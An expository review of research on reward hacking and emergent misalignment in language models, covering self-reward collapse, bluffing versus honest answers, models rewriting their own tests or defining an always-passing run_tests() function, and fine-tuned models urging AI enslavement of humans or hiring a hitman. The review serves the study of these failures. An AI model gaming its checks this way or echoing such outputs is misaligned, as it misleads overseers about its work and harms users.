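### A reward for agreeing with oneself

In language models, a simpler way to make a behaviour pay better as it spreads is to let the model's own answers determine the reward. Some developers train on problems without known solutions by sampling several answers and rewarding those that match the majority. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, analyses the case of two possible answers and three samples. An answer that the model gives with probability p matches the majority unless both other samples disagree, so it earns 1 − (1 − p)² on average. The other answer earns 1 − p². The return gap is

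g = p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1,

which changes sign at one half. Each problem on its own therefore has two attractors. The correct answer doesn't appear in the formula, so a model that starts out right 40% of the time will drift towards being always wrong.

The model also uses the same parameters for every problem, which can pull all its answers towards one. In Ding's simulations, training on few problems made the model more confident in its initial answer to each, while training on many made it give the same answer to everything. Near the critical number of problems, runs with identical settings split between these two outcomes. Sampling noise determined the outcome within about the first 100 passes through the data, and the runs then stayed in that state, although some had only partially collapsed to a single answer.

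The mechanism also appeared in a small transformer, which never collapsed when its architecture prevented updates from shifting all answers together. Restoring that shared shift brought the collapse back. Each setting had six seeds, too few to establish two modes. Ding set out to explain work on language models by He and colleagues, which found a similar dependence on data set size. Training was stable with up to 128 problems, while 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking.

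### A race between honesty and bluffing

Rewards from an outside checker can also depend on what the model has practised. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained language models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters on tasks where bluffing is always rewarded. In their main task, a model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. It earns a reward b for saying that the statement follows, with no proof required. It earns r for saying that the statement does not follow, but only if it also lists everything that does follow and a checker accepts the list. When the statement does not follow, the model can either bluff and be sure of b, or attempt an honest answer and earn r with probability s.

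Honesty's advantage is s·r − b, so honesty should spread if s·r/b is above 1. This advantage would be constant if s never changed, a situation the researchers created with a "lottery" that rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the model's initial success rate, regardless of their quality. All nine lottery runs that started below the threshold collapsed into bluffing. Of nine matched runs with a real checker, five stayed honest or returned to honesty, two were undecided and two collapsed. The checker rewards only valid attempts, so s improves as long as the model keeps making them. Bluffing spreads at first, but honesty recovers if s rises far enough before the attempts stop.

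The starting model succeeded in 77% of its attempts. When s·r/b started at 0.95, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% in all four runs checked, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. When it started at 0.93, one of two runs survived. The two runs had matching honesty and success rates for the first 30 steps, after which the run that survived fell further than the other. In a simulation fitted to runs at other payoffs, a run at 0.93 had a 15–59% chance of surviving, as one would expect if the starting model were close to the separator.

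Training at a generous payoff raised the success rate to 87%, so honesty can sustain itself down to an initial ratio of about 0.77/0.87, or 0.89. Between 0.89 and 1, both policies are stable, because a practised honest model gains from staying honest, while a model that has stopped attempting the task gains from bluffing and no longer improves. Below 0.89 only bluffing is stable, and above 1 only honesty is, provided the other terms in the update have become negligible.

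On a harder version of the task, earlier training made a large difference at the same reward. Three runs from the ordinary starting model fell to 4–15% honest verdicts and had recovered to only 20–47% after 160 steps. Three runs from a model first trained with rewards only for valid proofs and lists never fell below 67%. This gap may not reflect two attractors, because the low runs were still climbing and their success rate had already passed the threshold, so they might well have joined the others with more training. Runs at lower rewards, which ended with at most 3% honest verdicts, are better candidates for a stable bluffing state.

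### How chance picks the side

A model can't learn from an exploit it never samples. If an exploit appears in 0.1% of answers, a batch of 256 has a 23% chance (1 − 0.999²⁵⁶) of containing at least one example, and a batch of 1,024 has a 64% chance. Over 300 batches of 256, the model will produce about 77 examples, so at this frequency luck mainly affects when the exploit starts to spread. A far rarer exploit might never appear in some runs, and the model would stay honest in those runs because it had no examples to learn from.

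In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on puzzles in which a familiar tool, such as a key for a chest, sometimes stops working. After two failures, the best move is to switch to another tool, and the researchers varied how often the training games showed that switch. Of 210 reinforcement learning runs, 138 learned to switch on none of nine test puzzles, 53 learned it on all nine, and 19 fell in between. These runs cover 21 combinations of rarity and group size, and the ten runs of each combination start from ten different pretrained models, so the pooled histogram does not show the outcome distribution of a single training setup.

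The researchers could predict a run's odds of learning the switch before training by counting the groups of sampled answers in which at least one attempt would switch and win. About 10 such groups gave a run a one-in-ten chance, 35 gave even odds, and 80 gave nine in ten. A second winning attempt in the same group added little. With 102,400 attempts in total, nine of ten runs learned the switch when groups had four attempts, but only one of ten did when groups had 256. The switch is a skill the developers wanted, but the updates depend only on reward, so a similar count should predict whether a run learns an exploit, though with a different threshold.

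The failed runs were not at a second attractor. When the researchers continued training 30 of them, 21 learned the switch. At a level of rarity where no run had succeeded, 15 of 20 runs succeeded when given four to eight times the budget. One uninterrupted run succeeded for nine of ten seeds, but splitting the same budget into eight runs, each restarted from the pretrained model, succeeded for only three. If each step had carried the same small chance of a breakthrough, restarting would have reduced success much less. The failed runs therefore seem to have been making slow progress, although the short runs also had less time for a breakthrough to become measurable.

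Sampling noise can therefore determine which of two stable endpoints a run reaches when the run is near a separator, as in the bluffing runs at 0.93. Far from a separator, noise affects only how long the run takes to reach its endpoint.

### When a wrong answer earns the same reward

Many exploits earn the same reward as an honest solution, because a verifier that accepts a wrong answer gives it a reward of 1, just as it does a right one. The return gap between the two is then zero, so the growth equation predicts no change in their proportions. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) use this case as the baseline in *Wrong the Same Way* and study two departures from it.

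The ordinary policy gradient favours whichever accepted answer is already more common. If the model gives a wrong but accepted answer with probability π₁, the right answer with probability π₂, and any accepted answer with probability V, the log-odds between the two change at a rate proportional to

(π₁ − π₂)(1 − V).

This has a separator where the two are equally common, but the push away from it weakens as V approaches 1. With 10% wrong and 30% right answers, the rate is −0.12, but with 20% wrong and 78% right, it is only about −0.01. A run may therefore stop at a mixture of the two that the reward does almost nothing to maintain.

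The other departure arises because prompts share parameters. Training on a prompt whose verifier rejects a wrong answer also makes that answer less likely on other prompts, while training on a prompt whose verifier accepts it makes it more likely. When the shared updates reinforce each other, a wrong answer tends to spread if the rate at which it is accepted when the model gives it is higher than the overall pass rate. As honest solving improves, the pass rate rises above the acceptance rates of more of these exploits. An exploit can therefore spread early in training and die out later instead of locking itself in. If an exploit works on every prompt, its acceptance rate always stays above the pass rate.

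Li and colleagues tested this on a two-layer transformer that multiplied single digits, using 64 prompts and ten seeds per setting. Initially, 12.8% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. Training reduced this to 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted on only one prompt, but left an average of 16% when the same wrong answer was accepted on all prompts. Nine of the runs with a shared wrong answer ended between 2% and 22%, and one ended at 56%, which is an outlier rather than a second group. With the learning rate tripled, wrong answers increased in all ten runs. When each prompt had its own copy of the network, the number of prompts on which the same wrong answer was accepted no longer mattered.

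Sharing also affects larger models. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained a three-billion-parameter model to judge programs, rewarding it for calling correct programs correct also taught it to call buggy ones correct. After ten steps it recognised 26% of buggy programs, compared with 92% in a run trained without correct programs. The model in that second run then called every correct program buggy.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, combine these effects in one condition, where RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are hacks. It grows when

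leakage + q × bias > 0.

The bias measures how differently the updates for hacks and for correct answers change the weights, and it is never negative. Leakage is positive if learning to give correct answers instead of rejected ones also favours hacks, and negative if it works against them. With a leakage of −0.2 and a bias of 1, hacks would spread only once they made up more than 20% of accepted answers. This threshold would be a separator if both numbers stayed fixed, but they change during training.

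In their simulations, the share of correct answers rose when hacks initially made up 10% of accepted answers, rose and then fell when they made up 30%, and fell from the start when they made up 50%. They also fine-tuned a language model with half a billion parameters on equal numbers of correct answers and hacks, then used reinforcement learning to train it to replace digits, with a verifier that checked only the last two. Afterwards, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct on average over five seeds. If even one seed had learned to answer correctly, the average would have been about 20%, so all five must have learned to hack.

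Experiments on larger models also suggest that the outcome depends on how common an exploit is at the start and how it relates to honest solving. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on arithmetic with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a chosen word or phrase. When the word was "Certainly", the models added it to mostly sound reasoning and stopped improving. When it was "python", they wrote imitation code with invented results, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Across many three-token phrases, those that usually accompanied wrong answers took over if they were common at the start and faded if they were rare. Phrases that usually accompanied correct answers could spread even if they were rare at the start.

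Rare phrases seem to have faded because of negative leakage, since a phrase that guarantees acceptance never earns less than honest solving. But each phrase had only one training run, so the results compare different exploits and can't show whether one recipe produces different outcomes. The runs also lasted only 500 steps. Honest solving reached about 90% under a perfect verifier, so a guaranteed exploit would still have a ten-point advantage, and a faded phrase could return if the model sampled it again.

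Accidental errors in real test suites may be much less dangerous than these planted ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined incorrect programs that pass weak tests.

 

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found that the share of such programs fell in one of three model families and stayed flat in the other two, even when training ran twice as long. The growth equation predicts a flat share when two answers earn equal rewards.

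### Which reward hacks are bistable

For a hack and honest solving both to be stable, each must earn more reward than the other once it is established. A hack that always earns the full reward can't meet this condition, because honest solving can at best match it. Suppose instead that an exploit works 90% of the time, while honest solving works 20% of the time at first and could reach 95%. Suppose also that practice closes the remaining gap to 95% at a rate of 10% per unit of time, multiplied by the share of honest answers. Solving the growth equation with this learning rule shows that the exploit's frequency can grow by a factor of about 283 before honest solving's success rate overtakes the exploit's. An exploit that starts in 0.1% of answers rises to 28% and then dies out. One that starts in more than 0.35% takes over permanently, because the model stops practising honest solving. Chance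 differences in early samples could put some runs of the same training recipe above that threshold and leave others below it.

If the same exploit worked every time, its advantage would never fall below five points, and it would eventually take over from any starting frequency, though more slowly in a model that was good at solving the tasks honestly.

| Kind of reward hack | Long-run outcome if nothing else suppresses it |
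|---|---|
| Always earns full reward, while honest solving sometimes fails | One attractor, hacking; honest runs have not started yet |
| Sometimes fails or pays less, and honest solving can overtake it with practice | Two attractors within a limited range of payoffs |
| Agreement with the model's own majority answer | Two attractors for each problem |
| Wrong answers that earn the same as right ones | Weak drift towards the more common answer, which fades as everything passes |
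| Works on few prompts, while the others reject the same answer | Usually dies out as honest solving improves |

A hack can also change category as the model learns to carry it out. *From Rebound to Remedy*, a 2026 study of coding models that could rewrite their own tests, describes this happening. At first the rewritten tests failed too, and between about steps 10 and 25 the models went back to solving the problems. They solved few of the harder ones and returned to rewriting tests, this time successfully. A developer who stopped training at step 20 would have seen the models solving problems honestly and missed their later return to hacking.

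In a pulse experiment, developers would fine-tune an honest model to hack in a small share of its answers. This would test whether the honest policy is stable or the model has merely not started hacking. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) come close to this test in *Countdown-Code*, using a seven-billion-parameter model. When they removed every example of hacking from the earlier fine-tuning data, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, but a trace of such examples was enough for it to spread. If the honest policy is stable in this model, it is stable only at hacking rates below the one those few examples produced.

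## Narrow and general misalignment as competing solutions

Supervised fine-tuning lacks the feedback loop of reinforcement learning, but two behaviours can still compete if both fit the data. The best-studied case is emergent misalignment. A model trained on harmful examples from one domain can become harmful only in that domain or harmful everywhere, and both behaviours fit the examples.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. Its answers to other questions also included claims that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before fine-tuning and about 50%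 for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1. Models trained on the same insecure code did not become broadly misaligned when the user in the training examples had asked for it. The researchers therefore suspect that the effect depends on the intent implied by the examples.

Two of these researchers had already noted in *Open problems in emergent misalignment* that the size of the effect differs between seeds, but they didn't say whether the results form groups. Betley and colleagues later plotted results from five seeds for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only as an average and range, which can't show whether the results form groups.

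### Forcing a model to stay narrow

In the research update *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model to give bad medical advice but otherwise behave normally. Diluting the bad medical advice with good advice from other domains did not work. The model still became generally misaligned when a sixth of the examples were bad. When there was enough good advice to prevent this, the model hardly learned to give bad medical advice.

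| Training data | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | about 60% | about 40% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1:12 with good advice | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice, with a penalty on changes elsewhere | up to 65% | 0% |

Researchers disagree about how well such mixing works in general. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* attributes much of the disagreement to the standard test, because lengthening its questions substantially changes the measured rate of misalignment.

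The method that worked adds a penalty to the training loss:

L = L_medical + λ × KL.

L_medical is the usual loss on the bad medical advice. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the model's predictions in other domains have moved from those of the original chat model. If P and Q are two sets of probabilities for the next token, one standard form is

KL = Σ P ln(P/Q),

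which is zero only when they are identical. Suppose the original model gives a harmful word a probability of 1%. If fine-tuning raises this to 2%, the divergence is 0.003, but if it raises it to 40%, the divergence is 0.46. The penalty therefore tolerates small side effects and strongly opposes large ones. To compute it, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each medical example as a similar one in another domain, such as finance.

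The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a weaker penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers to general questions until the researchers scaled up the weight changes from fine-tuning. These models had learned general misalignment, but too weakly for it to show. With a stronger penalty, scaling up the changes did not produce misaligned answers to general questions, and Soligo and colleagues used only these models as examples of the narrow solution. Two runs that both score 0% on a behavioural test can therefore differ in whether they have learned general misalignment.

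Very small data sets can also produce narrow misalignment without a penalty. The researchers trained for many epochs on about four examples with a rank-1 adapter (the smallest possible low-rank adapter), or on 15 to 25 with a rank-32 adapter. These models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin. With five examples, the rank-1 adapter sometimes became generally misaligned. This five-example setup would suit a study with many seeds, because runs close to a threshold are the most likely to split. Every run would have to use the same five examples, since the choice of examples could also decide the outcome.

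### Efficiency and stability

Soligo and colleagues compared three pairs of narrow and general models to find out why ordinary training tends to produce the general solution. One pair used a steering vector (a fixed vector added to the model's internal state), one used a rank-1 adapter, and one used a rank-32 adapter. All three methods changed only layer 24 of a 48-layer model.

Here, a solution is efficient if it reaches a low loss with a small weight change. If fine-tuning changes the original weights θ by Δ, one can test this by setting the weights to θ + sΔ and measuring the loss on the bad medical advice for many values of s. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger change to reach their lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solution's lowest loss.

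Stability describes how slowly the loss rises when noise disturbs the solution. The researchers replaced the learned parameters x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y,

where y is random noise at right angles to x. If y is as long as x, the total length doesn't change. With ε = 0.6, for example, the result keeps 80% of the original x and adds 60% of the noise. At every noise level and in all three pairs, the loss rose more for the narrow solution.

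Surprisingly, a generally misaligned model fits medical examples better than one that specialises in them. One of the researchers suggests in the discussion below the post that this may be because a narrow model has to identify a question as medical before giving bad advice, and the loss heavily penalises occasional failures to do so. Suppose a general model always gives the correct training token a probability of 50%. A narrow model gives it 55% in 95% of cases, but only 1% in the other 5%, where it fails to identify the domain. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at 52%, but its average loss is also higher, at 0.80 compared with 0.69 for the general model.

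A reader objected that language models recognise medical questions easily and could treat doubtful cases as medical. Another pointed out that GPT-4o wrote the training examples from a short instruction to give subtly harmful advice. A model could reproduce them by learning something close to that instruction, but a narrow model would also have to learn when to apply it. The measurements of efficiency and stability don't show which of these explanations is right.

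### Removing the penalty

In the key test, Soligo and colleagues took narrowly misaligned models, removed the penalty, and continued training on the bad medical advice. The models reverted to the general solution with both steering vectors and low-rank adapters. The researchers also report that adding the penalty to a generally misaligned model eventually makes its misalignment narrow.

| Starting model | Further training on bad medical advice | End state |
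|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | Without penalty | General |
| Narrowly misaligned model | Without penalty | General |
| Original chat model | With strong penalty | Narrow |
| Generally misaligned model | With strong penalty | Narrow |

The reversion test is stronger evidence of attraction than a histogram of seeds would be, because it varies the starting point and follows the model as it moves. It also counts against a flat landscape, where the narrow models would have stayed narrow, since the training data contained only medical questions and no example directly encouraged harm elsewhere.

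The same result suggests that the narrow solution is not an attractor of ordinary fine-tuning. It has a higher loss, and training moves away from it as soon as the penalty is gone. The penalty resembles the push c in the tilted double well. Without it, both starting points lead to the general solution, and with a strong penalty, both lead to the narrow one, so there seems to be only one attractor at each setting. Both solutions might be stable at some penalty in between, in which case slowly raising λ and then lowering it would produce hysteresis. But the models trained with a weak penalty had learned a suppressed form of general misalignment, which suggests a gradual change instead of a jump.

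The test also doesn't show how strongly training keeps a model at the general solution. Finding out would take a pulse experiment on a generally misaligned model. Another reader of the post asked whether a path of low loss joins the two solutions or a barrier separates them. The reversion suggests that any barrier is too low to stop ordinary training, but measuring the loss along the line between the solutions would test this more directly.

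General misalignment can also return while a constraint is still in place. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that penalises changes in selected internal features of a model. It worked well for one epoch, but misalignment came back with further training. A short run with no misalignment is therefore weak evidence that the constraint has created a new stable state.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model became misaligned, recovered after only 40 safe examples, and stayed aligned through the second round of risky training. This dependence on history looked like hysteresis, but the apparent stability came largely from a superficial feature of the data, as the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths,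 the second round of risky training made the model misaligned again.

### An effect in one seed but not the other

The reversion test used one kind of model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested how widely the effect occurs. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and separately on secure code, using two seeds. Each model then completed 240 unfinished sentences (such as "When my existence is threatened, I would") three times. Another language model scored the completions from 0 (misaligned) to 10 (aligned). They measured the effect as the average score after training on secure code minus the average after training on insecure code.

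Two models showed a significant effect with both seeds, and three with only one seed. Six showed none, and the last model had results for only one seed. The table lists the five models with an effect. Its last column gives the latest checkpoint, out of 40 steps, at which the insecure and secure versions did not yet differ significantly.

| Model | Effect, seed 100 | Effect, seed 200 | Last step without a significant effect |
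|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 | 8 and 8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | 24 and 12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 | 28 (seed 200) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) | 36 (seed 200) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 | 32 (seed 200) |

The three models with an effect in only one seed are weak evidence for two basins of attraction with one seed on each side of the separator, because the two seeds don't differ significantly in any of them. The p-values imply standard errors of about 0.5 for Llama-3.1-70B, 1 for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and 0.3 for Qwen3-30B-Base, which are large enough to account for the differences between seeds. Llama-3.1-70B also missed the 5% threshold very narrowly with seed 100.

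Low statistical power would explain the pattern without any split. If both runs of a model had the same true effect, equal to the average of the two measured ones, exactly one run would be significant about 25% of the time for Llama-3.1-70B, 50% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and 40% for Qwen3-30B-Base. The non-significant effects are also all positive, whereas a run in an aligned basin should show an effect near zero. All three are base models, and Betley and colleagues found that a base model fine-tuned on code answered every question with code. Schreiber and Goldstein excluded completions of this kind, which probably left fewer scores to average.

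A late transition is also plausible. In the three models with a one-seed effect, the difference became significant only in the last 12 steps of training, later than in any run of the two consistent models. The seeds without a significant effect may have needed only a few more steps. This explanation overlaps with low power, because a slowly growing effect takes longer to reach significance if the measurement is noisy. Training both seeds for another epoch and collecting more completions would help separate the explanations. If one seed then levelled off near zero while the other kept a large effect, two basins would become a serious possibility, and it would be worth running 20 or 30 seeds.

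The seeds also differed in when truthfulness declined. Schreiber and Goldstein tracked scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base's scores fell from almost the start of training with seed 200, but with seed 100 they fell only after the model had fully learned to write insecure code. Llama-3.1-70B's scores fell early with seed 100 and late with seed 200. So a model can learn the narrow task before the broader change or along with it, and chance may influence which happens. Two seeds per model are too few to show whether these are distinct paths or the ends of a continuous range.

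### Stopping before the general solution appears

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment comes from training for too long. The seven affected runs had learned an average of 93% of the insecure coding task at their last checkpoint without significant misalignment. Five had learned at least 90%, and the other two had learned 75% and 87%. OpenAI doesn't give customers intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, so the researchers cut that model's learning rate to 3% of the default instead. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance.

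Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would help. In their Qwen runs, the models trained on secure and insecure code began to differ in misalignment after about 40 of more than 300 steps, while performance on the coding task kept improving. The disagreement is partly about what counts as safe. Schreiber and Goldstein accept a checkpoint if the difference is not statistically significant, so a smaller test would make more checkpoints look safe. Betley and colleagues also measured the log-probability of misaligned choices, which can show a change before it appears in sampled answers. This log-probability rose steadily in the models trained on insecure code.

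An early-stopped model may have started moving towards general misalignment without yet showing it. Schreiber and Goldstein tested this by giving two early-stopped models hostile instructions, for example to be evil. Early-stopped Qwen3-235B then gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, close to the fully trained version (52–53%) and well above the version trained on secure code (21–27%). Early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time when told to be evil, closer to its secure-code version (36%) than to its fully trained version (74%). For Qwen3-235B, early stopping seems to hide the misalignment, much as the weak penalty did in Soligo and colleagues' experiments.

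Early stopping also failed when the training data were closer to the test questions. After fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, all 12 models scored as misaligned. On average, this happened when the training loss had made only 39% of its total improvement, and no model completed 90% of the improvement without becoming misaligned. Some of this misalignment was not emergent, because the test included questions about human safety, which the medical examples directly affect. Even so, the contrast with insecure code suggests that the delay before general misalignment appears depends on the data, and developers can't assume there will be a delay.

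### Twenty-nine learning schedules

If ordinary fine-tuning had a second attractor, changing the learning-rate schedule might send some runs there. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for one by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice under 29 schedules. Some lowered the learning rate smoothly, and others repeatedly raised and lowered it, which might move a model out of one minimum and into another.

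The researchers looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. A large gap in alignment would suggest that the better run had reached a different solution. On 24 questions about potentially harmful topics, the largest gap was 14 points on a 100-point scale. It fell to 9 points with 50 questions, 4 with 100 and 1.5 with 320. The gap came almost entirely from having too few questions, so studies that compare seeds on the usual eight questions may find similarly misleading gaps.

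This measure would have missed the narrow solution, because Soligo and colleagues found that it has a higher loss than the general one. A narrow run would still have stood out by its good alignment score. Such an outlier is unlikely, because the runs averaged only 18 out of 100 on the full set of 320 questions, and those with lower training loss tended to have worse alignment scores (correlation 0.84). If the 29 runs were independent, they would very probably include an outcome that occurs in one run in ten. But similar schedules produced similar training curves, so the runs provide less evidence than 29 independent ones would.

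Zhang and colleagues offer two interpretations of their result. The runs may all have reached the same minimum, or different minima that all produce emergent misalignment. Only the first implies a single loss basin, but both are consistent with a single behavioural attractor. The test covered one model and one data set, so it doesn't rule out a second attractor in other models or data sets.

### Whether different fine-tunes share a mechanism

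If many harmful data sets lead to the same attractor, general misalignment, then models trained on different ones should change internally in similar ways. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) tested this on three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one trained on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless advice about extreme sports. They looked for the attention heads (components that carry information between positions in a text) that most moved each model's internal state towards misalignment. Three of the 368 candidate heads ranked in the top five in all three models. If the top heads were random and independent, the chance of even one such overlap would be about 1 in 1,000.

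When Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of each model's top five heads with that of the original model, misaligned answers fell from 39% to 23% for the medical model, from 51% to 13% for the financial one and from 42% to 11% for the sports one. Replacing random heads from the same layers had much less effect. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Moving their outputs from one fine-tuned model to another recovered between 59% and 119% of those heads' effect on the preference for misaligned answers. But all three models share one starting model, and Haseeb and Tahir did not test whether the same heads reappear with other training seeds.

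The similarity weakens when the training data are less alike. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared the "misalignment directions" of different fine-tuned models. A model's misalignment direction is the average difference between its internal states for misaligned and aligned answers. In one family of models, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had −0.04, which is no similarity. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised them from 4.5% to 15.3%.

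Much of the misalignment depends on the form of the examples. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content, the rate of misalignment fell by about half on average. Haseeb and Tahir's three data sets all consist of requests for advice, so the shared heads they found may belong to a mechanism specific to that format.

Models with the same overall rate can also misbehave in different ways. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 data sets and measured eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly identical rates on the original eight questions often had very different profiles. Each combination had only one seed, so the results don't show whether repeated runs of one recipe would differ in this way. If they did, a histogram of the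 overall rate could have a single peak even though the runs had settled into distinct behaviours.

Describing general misalignment as "harm everywhere" is a simplification. Li and colleagues measured how far each test question lay from the training examples in the original model's internal representation. The fine-tuned models' answers tended to be less harmful as this distance grew, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data set. A model told to be evil showed no such consistent pattern, so the fine-tuned models had not just adopted an evil character in every context. Narrow and general misalignment may therefore be two ends of a range in how far the harm spreads. Training runs that use the same recipe could stop at different points in this range, and only a test with questions at many distances would show whether they cluster.

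## Predicting the outcome before training starts

A training recipe determines the distribution of outcomes, but not the outcome of any single run. If 60% of a recipe's runs end in reward hacking, even a forecaster who knows the recipe perfectly will misjudge 40% of individual runs. Developers can still use the 60% figure to choose between recipes.

Some properties of a training run vary so little that a single number is enough to forecast them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, developers can predict a model's overall loss before training by extrapolating from smaller models, but this method is much less reliable for individual capabilities that appear abruptly. Forecasts of behaviour therefore address narrower questions, such as when a model will start hacking, which flaw it will exploit, or whether a data set will make it misaligned.

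### Simulating the onset of reward hacking

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) predict the onset of hacking, defined as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on programming problems with a planted loophole. In the main version, the prompt says that a function called run_tests() will check the solution, but doesn't show the function. A model that writes its own run_tests() to approve any solution earns the same reward as for a correct program. The data cover 325 runs of 33 recipes, with more than 19 million sampled answers.

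For each training prompt, SimHack tracks only the probabilities that the model solves the problem, hacks, or does something else. It does not track the network's weights. Deng and colleagues estimate the starting probabilities by sampling the original model, 1,024 times per prompt in the main version. Each simulated training step has three parts.

First, the recipe determines which prompts come up and how many answers the model gives to each. The simulator then draws a behaviour at random for each answer. If each answer to a prompt has a 2% chance of being a hack, 16 answers will include at least one hack 28% of the time.

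Second, like GRPO, the simulator scores each answer by subtracting the average reward for all answers to the same prompt and dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards. One hack among 15 failures with equal rewards scores 3.9, but a hack in a group where half the answers succeed scores only 1.

Third, the scores change the probabilities. Let Δ be the shift in a behaviour's log-odds on one prompt since the start of training. Leaving out a term that smooths the changes over time, the update is

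Δ_new = Δ + η(A·Δ + b),

where η follows the learning rate. A strengthens or weakens the shift that has already built up, and b adds a new one. Both depend on the answers just drawn, through learned numbers for how strongly a hack or a correct answer on one prompt affects every other prompt. A hack can therefore make hacking more likely on prompts that were not in the batch.

Repeating these steps to the end of training gives one simulated run, and 100 such runs give a distribution of onsets. The researchers fitted the learned numbers to ten real runs of the smaller model that all used the same recipe. They then predicted the onset for the larger model under eight recipes that differed in prompt order, learning rate and number of answers per prompt, and compared the predictions for each recipe with ten real runs.

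As a benchmark, they repeatedly split the ten real runs in half and used five to predict the other five.

| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs of the same recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation between predicted and real median onsets | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Average penalty for errors in the 20th percentile | 7.9% | 8.3% |

A simulator can beat real runs because the median of five runs is a poor estimate. If onsets follow a bell curve, an average disagreement of 23.5% implies a standard deviation between seeds of about 40% of the typical onset. Even the median of all ten real runs would have missed the median of each half by roughly 12%, so SimHack was about as accurate as this test could detect. Its advantage nearly disappears at the 20th percentile, the step by which a fifth of runs have started hacking. A cautious developer would care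 most about that figure, and SimHack predicted it less accurately than the real runs did for three of the eight recipes.

Both methods have zero error for the recipe with the lowest learning rate, probably because hacking never became dominant. Deng and colleagues record the last training step as the onset for any run where hacking doesn't become dominant. Without this recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. Recording onsets this way could also mislead someone looking for two modes, because runs that stopped before a late transition would form a sharp peak at the last step.

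The ten small reference runs use about 133 GPU hours, while a single run of the larger model uses about 49. Estimating the starting probabilities also requires about a million sampled answers, roughly as many as 20 typical runs of the larger model use. But sampling takes less compute than training, and one estimate works for every recipe with the same starting model.

### Why the initial hacking rate does not settle the onset

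A forecast would take much less compute if it used only how often the model hacks before training. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) gives this idea partial support. The company secretly rewarded a one-billion-parameter Llama model for using a chosen word in stories about an ancient forest. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.8% of stories before training and in half of them after 11 steps. "Midnight" took 18 steps to rise from 1.6% to half, and "copper" took 45 to rise from 0.31%. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and was still just below half after 100 steps.

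The log-odds for the first two words rose by about 0.23 per step, which fits the growth equation for a constant return gap. At that rate "Tuesday" would have needed only 28 steps, but about four in five of the early batches of 128 stories contained no example of it.

Prime Intellect also found that how soon the hidden word becomes common depends on the task the developer intended to reward. With identical prompts and the same hidden word, the word appeared in half of the answers after 38 steps when the intended task was nearly impossible, and after 77 when the model could steadily improve at it. Prime Intellect reports only one figure per setting, so chance may explain some of these differences.

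In the programming experiments, a starting model that hacked more often sometimes took considerably longer to reach the onset than one that hacked less. Even for a single starting model with the same initial hacking rate, changing the prompt order, the learning rate or the number of answers per prompt moved the onset substantially. More answers per prompt made the onset earlier, partly because a step with 64 answers per prompt has four times as many chances to hack as a step with 16.

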